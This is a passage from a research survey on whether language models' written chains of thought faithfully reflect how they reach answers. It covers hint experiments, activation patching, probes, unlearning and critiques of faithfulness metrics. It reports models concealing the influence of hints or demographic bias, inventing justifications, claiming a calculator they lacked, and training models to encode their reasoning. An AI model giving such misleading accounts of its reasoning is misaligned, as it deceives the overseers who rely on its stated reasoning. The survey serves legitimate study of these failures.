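| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
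| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) 3.25%, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 1.23%, DeepSeek-R1 0.37% |

Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't publish their chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a longer reasoning limit. With the short limit it often declined to answer for lack of information, and with the long one it tended to invent reasons for "yes" or "no".

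Ambiguous questions could account for much of the lowest rates. Earlier versions of the study had rates of 3.2 to 19.6%, which fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed more of the ambiguous questions. In a human check, about 2% of the remaining pairs were judged ambiguous, and nine of the sixteen rates are below 2%. That much ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%.

Another possibility is that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls, and its written reasoning does produce its answer, but from wrong facts. In about half of the flagged pairs (the median over eight models), the facts changed between the two questions but the style of argument did not. Arcuschin and colleagues point to a further 18% (also a median) where only the argument changed, which recall can't explain. But a language model identified those changes of argument, and human annotators agreed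 with only about a third of the changes it reported. So the evidence for a hidden lean is good, but it is much less certain how often the chain was written to justify it.

Reversal can't prove that a chain is faithful either, because a model could answer both questions consistently for reasons it never writes down. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated search for other hidden influences, again without planted hints. The search found chains that gave a wrong cause for the model's choice, and others that omitted important parts of the decision.

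### Illogical shortcuts in mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for chains of reasoning that reach a correct answer through a step that doesn't follow. They used 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. A language model picked out the steps that each correct solution relied on and checked each one with eight yes/no questions. The researchers then reviewed every flagged solution by hand.

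One problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning mode off, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its written reasoning contains no such examination. Its final answer, n = 1 only, is correct.

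In a repeat of the automatic part with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, models with reasoning training had fewer such shortcuts.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode: 22.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 34.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 9.9% | DeepSeek-V3: 27.8% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B: 16.5% | Qwen 2.5-72B: 43.1% |

Memorised answers could produce this pattern, since a model can repeat an answer without proving it. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore tested the models on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, and still confirmed 14 shortcuts.

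These steps clearly lack logical support. It is harder to say whether they are also unfaithful, because the model may have tried one case and guessed the rest. If so, the chain is a fairly accurate record of bad reasoning, apart from the claim of careful examination. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the models can recognise the flaw as they write, because the stronger ones call the same step illogical when asked about it in a separate conversation. But recognising a mistake when asked to look for one doesn't mean that the model detected it while writing.

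### The incompleteness reply

In the three small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested, at least 80% of switched answers came with a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. They think these chains are often incomplete rather than unfaithful, and ran two other tests on them to support this view.

The filler-token test replaced the chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains flagged for omitting the hint passed. The rate reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with hints given as black squares beside the answers, and up to 72% in two larger models. This conflicts with Anthropic's impression that chains omitting a hint seldom help the model reach its answer. The chains that failed may have mattered too, because the model could still get the same answer from the hint in the prompt.

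The unlearning test trains the model to forget one step of the chain at a time, then has it answer without a chain. A chain passes if forgetting any one step changes that answer. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's testable chains passed, whatever the task or hint. Passing is weaker evidence of causal support, because the model never sees the chain when it answers. It suggests that the chain describes something the model relies on, not that the model used the written text.

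Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the hint would appear if the model had more chances to write it. They sampled 128 chains per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains kept, c is the number that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, the result was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the metadata or black squares hint, extra samples made little difference in the small models, but the larger Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints.

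They conclude that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. The experiment doesn't show this, because it increased the number of chains and not their length. The probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint also can't fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would already give 0.89, yet someone reading a single chain would still find no mention of him 87% of the time. In a check against human labels, only 36% of the mentions reported by the automatic judge were real, and with 16 chains a single false report is enough to count as success.

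Little direct evidence exists on whether chains mention a hint more often when it has more influence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared mentions of an authority's opinion with a measure of that opinion's influence inside the model. The correlation was almost exactly zero, but the sample was only 30 chains, selected partly for high influence, so the result doesn't settle the question.

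### Moving a hinted chain to an unhinted question

The better support for the reply comes from moving chains between prompts. Zaman and Srivastava moved whole chains and found that the chains carried part of the hint's effect. Macar and colleagues moved chains a piece at a time to see where in the chain that effect arises.

They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 10 points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its first sentence after the question, with the professor's suggestion removed, had the model continue 100 times, and recorded the answers. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

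The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, even though the professor no longer appeared anywhere. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also didn't immediately reject the borrowed reasoning, as it might have if the hint had produced obvious nonsense. These chains therefore leave out why they favour one answer, but they still push the model towards it.

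Part of the rise would occur with any chain that ends in the suggested answer, even one written without a hint. Comparing chains that reach that answer with and without a hint would show how much of the rise comes from the hint. Macar and colleagues have separate evidence that the hint changes how the model reasons, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. The model apparently stopped to reconsider less often when it was heading towards the professor's answer.

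They call this "nudged reasoning". At many points the model has to decide which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back, and the hint slightly biases each decision. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the same idea, suggests that the hint goes unmentioned because sentences in a chain mostly move the work forward, and mentioning the professor may not help with that. Training could also teach models to leave such mentions out.

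Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic task, where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. They changed only the name on the CV, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their chains, but the name affected which considerations the model wrote down, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. These differences help explain the bias in its decisions. A reader of any one chain would see only ordinary reasons for or against an interview, and would have to compare many chains with different names to notice the bias.

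## Intervening on the model's internal activations

A model can reach its answer by a route it never writes down, however carefully an experimenter edits the question or the chain of thought. To trace or block that route, researchers have to work on the model's internal activations. This requires access to the weights, so most studies use open models, almost all with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

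### Activations, probes and patches

A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer uses and adds to. One part of a layer works on each token separately, and another part, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. When the model has written "Alice is smart, so she is evil", the activations at "evil" may encode the conclusion that Alice is evil, and attention can bring that information to later tokens when the model works out whether she is sad.

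Researchers use three main tools on activations:

- A probe predicts something from them, such as the final answer.
- Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to them while the model writes, to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Activation patching copies them from one run into another. In the usual design, which *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes, the model answers correctly in one run and wrongly in another, where the input is altered. If copying a few activations from the first run into the second restores the right answer, they carry information that the model needs.

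A probe alone can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probes on Gemma-2-9B recovered the number of open brackets in a string 82% of the time, yet the model got none of the bracket-matching problems right.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed internal features that represent Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so it had apparently been working out the state without writing it. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which means that a two-step inference and a shortcut both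 contributed to the original answer.

### Patching a stated step

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applied patching to steps the model had written and predicted the exact wrong answer each patch should produce. Many patching studies measure only how much worse the answer gets, a decline that any damage to the model could cause.

The problems use invented names, so the model can't answer from memory. A short problem of this kind might be:

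- Facts: The teacher of Bavo is Grunkum. The neighbour of Grunkum is Tillop. The neighbour of Wesper is Dorrim.
- Query: Who is the neighbour of Bavo's teacher?

The model should write "Grunkum" as step 1 and "Tillop" as step 2. The test of step 1 then goes as follows:

1. Change the first fact so that Bavo's teacher is Wesper, and run the model again.
2. Save the activations at one layer where the model writes "Wesper" as step 1.
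3. Return to the original run and put the saved activations in place of those at "Grunkum". The visible text still says "Grunkum".
4. Let the model continue, and count the step as load-bearing only if the answer becomes "Dorrim".

The actual problems had two to six such steps, or hops. The researchers tested the 224 of 250 problems that Qwen3-4B solved in the required format.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answer became the predicted one |
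|---|---|
| Patch at the stated step, layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| Same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

When a name from a different problem was patched in as a further control, the model gave that name as its answer only 1 to 15% of the time. The controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation for the main result. Patches at the stated step stopped working by layer 20, probably because the model had already read the value.

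Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often an answer depends on a stated step. On the same items, 111 answers changed only under text editing and 14 only under patching. The gap between the two methods was 20 percentage points on two-hop problems and 7 on six-hop problems.

The patch is incomplete, which may explain part of this gap. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original value in the layers below, where the model can still read it, while a text edit changes the value at every layer. Even patching the fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so patching seems unable to reach the text-editing score. Causal support also concerns the effect of the written text, which a text edit measures directly. The patch tests only whether the model carries forward the value stored at that position and layer.

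The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse. At its best middle layer, 54.8% of steps passed. Its pass rate fell from 68% on two-hop problems to 30% on six-hop problems, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that the smaller model's written steps become narration as problems get harder.

A simpler explanation for much of this fall is that the model makes mistakes while finishing the altered problem. The strict criterion requires the model to finish that problem correctly, so it counts a step as idle even if the model uses the new value and then goes wrong. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format. Its text-editing score stayed 9 to 19 points above its patching score, so it also fell, from at least 77% at two hops to at most 49% at six.

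### The opposite result for the same model

In Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), *Bypassing the Rationale*, the same Qwen3-4B showed no measurable reliance on its chain. They replaced the activations at the chain's tokens with activations from a run without a chain, one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log probability of a reference answer. As a control, they patched the same number of tokens elsewhere. Their index is

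(chain drop − control drop) / (chain drop + control drop)

with a minimum of zero. If patching the chain lowers the log probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. They also set it to zero when both drops are tiny. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that combine several general facts, Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A model may be able to answer a general-knowledge question without written reasoning, but following six relations between invented names is much harder without it. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also found that grade-school mathematics problems tended to have a higher index when they required longer calculations.

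A result of zero can also be misleading. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that if the model reads the chain in an early layer and moves the information to other tokens, patching the chain in a later layer will have no effect. In their results, DialoGPT-large, an old model built for casual conversation, scored about ten times as high as Qwen3-8B, so the index doesn't seem to track useful reasoning. Two of the eleven models also have identical entries in every column, which looks like a copying error.

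### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, its activations at that point should predict the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about anachronisms, social behaviour, sports and the order of objects.

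The probe uses the model's activations at the last token before the chain. Subtracting the average for questions the model will answer "no" from the average for questions it will answer "yes" gives a direction, and the probe scores each new question by how closely its activations point in that direction. The table gives the probe's accuracy as AUC, the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question (0.5 is chance).

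| Task | AUC before the chain | Average accuracy gain from the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction (order of objects) | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 18–40% |

Probes were worst at predicting answers on logical deduction, where the chain of thought helped most. This suggests that the models worked out many of those answers while writing. On anachronisms, a probe could predict almost every answer before the model started writing, but those answers weren't necessarily final, since a misleading chain changed more than half of them in every model.

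Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed the answer. Random directions of the same size also reversed answers up to about half the time, the rate expected from guessing, but the probe's direction always reversed them more often.

In one example, a model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

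They argue that when the model confabulates, its reasoning is intact but is used to support a fixed answer, because the model has to choose a falsehood that fits. This is plausible for the Messi example, but confabulation alone was not the most common outcome. In a random sample of 200 steered responses with wrong answers, the automatic judge found that 47 confabulated, 40 drew conclusions that didn't follow from true premises, and 108 did both. Many of the reversals may therefore reflect damage to the model's reasoning.

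The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering altered an earlier commitment by the model. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate the two possibilities.

The result may not apply to reasoning models. In gpt-oss-20b, probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly changed answers on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

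Probes can also detect some influences that the chain leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to identify cases where a model follows a planted hint and then justifies the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The probes could identify these cases even when the chain gave little sign of them, and some could do so before the model had written anything.

Within a chain of reasoning, however, a probe may detect only the word that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on problems with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A second probe, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. In another test, on Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on,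 the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. The task and type of probe also differed, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

This objection applies less to probes that read activations before the chain, because the next word at that point is not the answer. It matters more for probes that track an answer through the chain, including the one Scalena and colleagues propose for stopping a chain once its answer is settled.

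### Removing and transferring concepts

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* tests which concepts a model uses when it answers with and without a chain of thought. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as cultural heritage or exam-style text.

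The researchers found the features active at the answer position in both runs and removed them from the run without a chain. Their measure is

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp is 0.5. Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. Overlap between the two runs predicted Δp poorly, so finding the same concepts in both isn't enough to show that they matter.

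The result depends strongly on the layer. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Δp peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, while in the Qwen3 models it was more stable. The researchers recommend reporting either the highest value or the average over layers, but these two figures can differ greatly for a model like Llama.

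They interpret a high Δp as evidence of faithfulness, but it can't show that the model used its chain. Suppose a model ignores its chain on Alice's problem and works out the answer internally in both runs. It would use the same concepts each time, and removing them would lower the probability of its answer. The chain would get a high score despite having no effect on the answer.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one. This raised the probability of correct answers to grade-school problems in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in a 70-million-parameter one. They took the activations at the end of the prompt, and only the chain-of-thought prompt included worked examples, so the copied features may reflect those examples rather than reasoning the model wrote.

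Randomly chosen features often helped more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many features. The result could also mean that the method for picking out important features doesn't work well.

A patching study needs a control that uses activations from another question, because these can also change the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment on only 32 problems. Activations from a chain for one word problem moved the output on a different problem towards what the model would produce with a chain, though less than activations from the same problem did. Some of the effect of patching may therefore come from a general push towards step-by-step answering rather than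 from the solution to a particular problem.

### Removing a step from the weights

A model can still use a fact stored in its weights after an experimenter deletes that fact from the chain. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the fact from the weights. Zaman and Srivastava later applied this unlearning test to hinted chains.

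For each sentence of a chain, Tutek and colleagues train a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence less probable. They change only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier work suggests that models store facts. They target only content words so that the model can still write reasoning. The chain passes the test if any altered copy, answering without a chain, gives a different answer from the original model.

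The experiments covered four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Between 22% and 71% of chains of thought passed the unlearning test, depending on the model and question set. In a version of Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, run for comparison, 16% to 65% passed. Unlearning gave the higher rate in 12 of the 16 combinations.

Two controls checked for wider damage. Scores on MMLU's exam questions hardly changed, and the altered models kept their original answers to 95 to 99% of other questions from the same set. Some chains could still pass by accident, because a single changed answer is enough. If each of five altered copies independently had a 3% chance of changing an unrelated answer, 14% of chains would pass by accident. This could account for much of the lowest pass rates but not the highest.

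Tutek and colleagues also found that the more successfully they suppressed a step, the more often the answer changed (a correlation of 0.94). They take this as evidence that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger training could also change answers by doing more accidental damage near the target.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because the training may not have removed the fact, the model may have another way to reach the answer, or the chain may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound.

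Participants rated how well individual steps supported the answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning those steps.

### The decline of influence along the chain

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which corrupts a step and cuts the rest of the chain, measures the step's influence from the scores that the model gives to possible answers. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one. The influence of the step is

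100 × (margin with the full correct chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the full correct chain|

The influence is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. This method still edits the text, but reading the scores can reveal a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same.

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the study places the peak of influence 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and suggests that later steps could be cut. The detailed results vary more. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, at steps 9 to 11 of 12 in bracket matching, and at steps 11 to 16 of 16 in PrOntoQA, a set of deductions about invented categories. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last step, so no decline followed.

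Deleting the rest of the chain also makes the scores hard to attribute to one step. A high score may come from losing the later steps, and a low score may mean the earlier steps were already enough.

Gemma-2-9B had an average influence of −52 on PrOntoQA, although it answered 99% of the problems correctly. The study concludes that the chain distracts Gemma from an answer it has already worked out. The wording of the corrupted steps might also explain the negative influence. In the published example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the correct answer is "false". If many of the problems had that answer, the added negative alone could have made the correct answer more likely.

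### Tracing a real calculation and a backward one

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual steps in three short chains. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features and mapped which features influenced which others. The map describes the approximation, so they checked its main links by suppressing features in the original model.

In the first chain, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The trace showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it was guessing, but they can't rule out that their method missed a calculation.

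In the third chain, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said the answer was 4. The trace showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model kept to the correct result whatever the user suggested.

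Editing the text could show that the suggestion changed the answer, but not that the model worked backwards to choose an intermediate value. The written 0.8 may well have helped produce the final 4, so the written reasoning could be a cause of the answer and still misrepresent where the 0.8 came from.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers already suspected what they would find in these examples, and searching a long chain of reasoning for an unknown influence would be much harder.

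## Whether the tests detect what they claim to detect

Nobody can directly observe how a language model reached an answer, so the results of faithfulness tests can't be checked against the actual process. If a test classifies 40% of reasoning chains as faithful, the true figure could still be 10% or 90%. One way to address this is to build cases where the process is known in advance and check whether the test classifies them correctly.

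### Two copies of a model with different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, call their version of this check Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", it works like this:

1. Edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both should now answer "No", for different reasons.
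2. Give the Berlin copy two explanations for answering "No": one names Berlin as the French capital, and the other names London.
3. Apply a faithfulness test to both explanations, and check whether the Berlin one scores higher.

The diagnosticity of a test F is the share of pairs in which the copy's own reason scores higher:

D(F) = (1/n) × Σ 1[F(own reason) > F(other reason)]

Here n is the number of pairs, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Random scores would give about 0.5.

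Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks:

- Fact checking, as in the Paris example.
- Analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to…". One copy can use the fact that Paris is a capital. The other has false capitals and can use only the fact that Paris is a French city.
- Object counting. Two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the count is still two for a copy that treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
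- Multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, with one fact changed in two different ways.

They compared seven measures. Four came from Lanham and colleagues: truncation, added mistakes, paraphrasing and filler. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The other two apply to explanations a model gives after its answer. Counterfactual Edits inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes, an explanation that doesn't mention the word fails. Simulatability measures how much the explanation helps another model predict the answer.

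The table gives the diagnosticity of the five measures that apply to chains of thought, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
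| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Many of these scores are no better than chance. Paraphrasing was the only measure that stayed above 0.5 throughout, and only five of its eight scores were significantly above 0.5. No measure scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-hop questions.

The fact-checking results are the most informative, because the edits clearly worked there. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each copy assigned a higher probability to its own reason than to the other copy's. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on analogies is hard to count as a success. On fact checking, the filler test picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other.

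Continuous scores, based on how far the answer's probability moves, did much better than yes/no verdicts. For Qwen2.5-7B on fact checking, the filler test rose from 0.008 with yes/no verdicts to 0.82 with continuous scores. The formula exaggerates this advantage because it counts ties as failures, and a yes/no test often gives both explanations the same verdict. On analogies, truncation rose from 0.014 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Ties probably also explain why Counterfactual Edits, a yes/no test, scored zero everywhere.

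A score near 0.5 is stronger evidence against using a test to measure faithfulness than against using it to measure causal support. "London is the capital of France" supports the answer "No" just as well as the Berlin version does, so a test that measures whether the text makes the model more likely to answer "No" could correctly give both the same score.

The known process is also rather artificial. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a statement in the prompt, and the researchers supplied the explanations. Scores were lower overall when the researchers changed the model's weights instead, or when they let the model write its own explanations.

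### Models trained to have known faults

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to reason in faulty ways. They then separately removed the chain of thought, reworded it, and replaced it with one about an unrelated task. They predicted a pattern of scores for each version.

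| Version | What its training chains contained | Removed | Reworded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy control | Correct reasoning | High | Near 0 | High |
| Encoded | Reasoning with numbers and key words in code | High | Negative | High |
| Internalised | Reasoning about a different task | High | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Correct reasoning, with the answer already in the prompt | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

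For removal and replacement, the score is

(log p − log p′) / (−log p − log p′)

where p is the probability of the answer with the original chain and p′ its probability after the intervention. Rewording uses the same formula with the sign reversed.

Compared with the healthy control, each fault showed up in the measure designed to detect it. The rewording signal was clearest early in training and later faded on one of the three tasks.

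Some of this success comes from the design of the tests. Removing the post-hoc model's chain left the correct answer in its prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. The internalised model already wrote irrelevant chains, so the replacement exchanged one irrelevant chain for another. The formula can also make a small effect look large. If a chain raises the probability of the answer from 20% to 90%, the score is 0.88, but a rise from 99% to 99.9% still gives 0.82.

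Faults that researchers build in may also differ from those that arise naturally. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) told seven open models the correct answer and asked them to justify it, much as in the post-hoc training data. Probes could distinguish the resulting chains from genuine solutions in all seven models. But in the two models they checked further, the probes did not help identify chains that people had labelled unfaithful.

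Probes did somewhat better when trained instead on chains in which the model switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes could partly identify the human-labelled cases among wrong answers, with an average AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is chance).

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency. The tests change some text and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. A model might pass even if it produces its answers and its explanations by separate internal routes that happen to agree. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

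The paper that introduced CC-SHAP compared it with eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama-2-7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

GPT-2, an old and weak model, got more extreme results on the same task. It scored 0% on truncation, filler and added mistakes, where a faithful model should change its answer, and 100% on paraphrasing and planted hints, where keeping the same answer counts as a pass. The edits didn't change its answers, so its scores reflect the pass rules more than its reasoning.

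CC-SHAP estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two patterns are. It makes these estimates by hiding random sets of words, so the text doesn't have to be edited by hand. Parcalabescu and Frank think this method comes closer to the model's internal workings, but say it too measures self-consistency.

Some newer tests partly answer this objection by changing the model internally. Unlearning alters the weights, and activation patching alters the values computed from them. However, unlearning can only test knowledge that the chain states. Parcalabescu and Frank also point out that even with access to the internals, it is unclear how closely the two routes must match for an explanation to count as faithful.

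The objection is weaker against claims about causal support. If changing a written step reliably changes the answer in a well-controlled test, we can conclude that the text affects the answer without knowing what happens inside the model.

*Position* (2026) accepts that many faithfulness tests measure forms of self-consistency and proposes training models to do better on them. Such training could make chains of thought more useful for predicting behaviour, but if Parcalabescu and Frank are right, better results on these tests would not show that the chains describe the model's computation.

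### The disguised-accuracy objection

A measure might also mainly track how good a model is at the task. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes and treated an answer that stayed the same with and without a chain as a sign of unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models.

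Some small models gave the same answer both times even though they did no better than guessing, because they favoured certain letters. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and calculated

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers unchanged by the chain) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling, without a chain)

After this correction, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in unfaithfulness, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a model's chains become less faithful simply because the model is more accurate, and they advise against using the measure to assess faithfulness.

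Part of the correlation probably comes from the correction itself, which raises the scores of models that know the answers. Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without a chain 90% of the time. The first nearly always picks B, so it picks the same letter after 90% of shuffles, and its score is 0.9/0.9, or 1. The second knows the answers and follows the correct option to its new letter, so it picks the same letter after only 30% of shuffles, and its score is 0.9/0.3, or 3.

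A good measure of causal support should also correlate somewhat with accuracy, because a model that can answer without a chain of thought has less need of one. The more useful test is to hold accuracy fixed and check whether the measure is still informative.

Angdembay and colleagues tested this on chains from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of more than 1,000 chains that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a test rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one.

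| Signal | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Removing steps changes the answer little | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Steps don't follow from the earlier text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Over all chains, only the judge distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning better than a baseline that used only whether the answer was wrong. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance. Step removal did worse than chance among correct answers, where faithful chains tended to look unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, which is a form of the backup-route problem.

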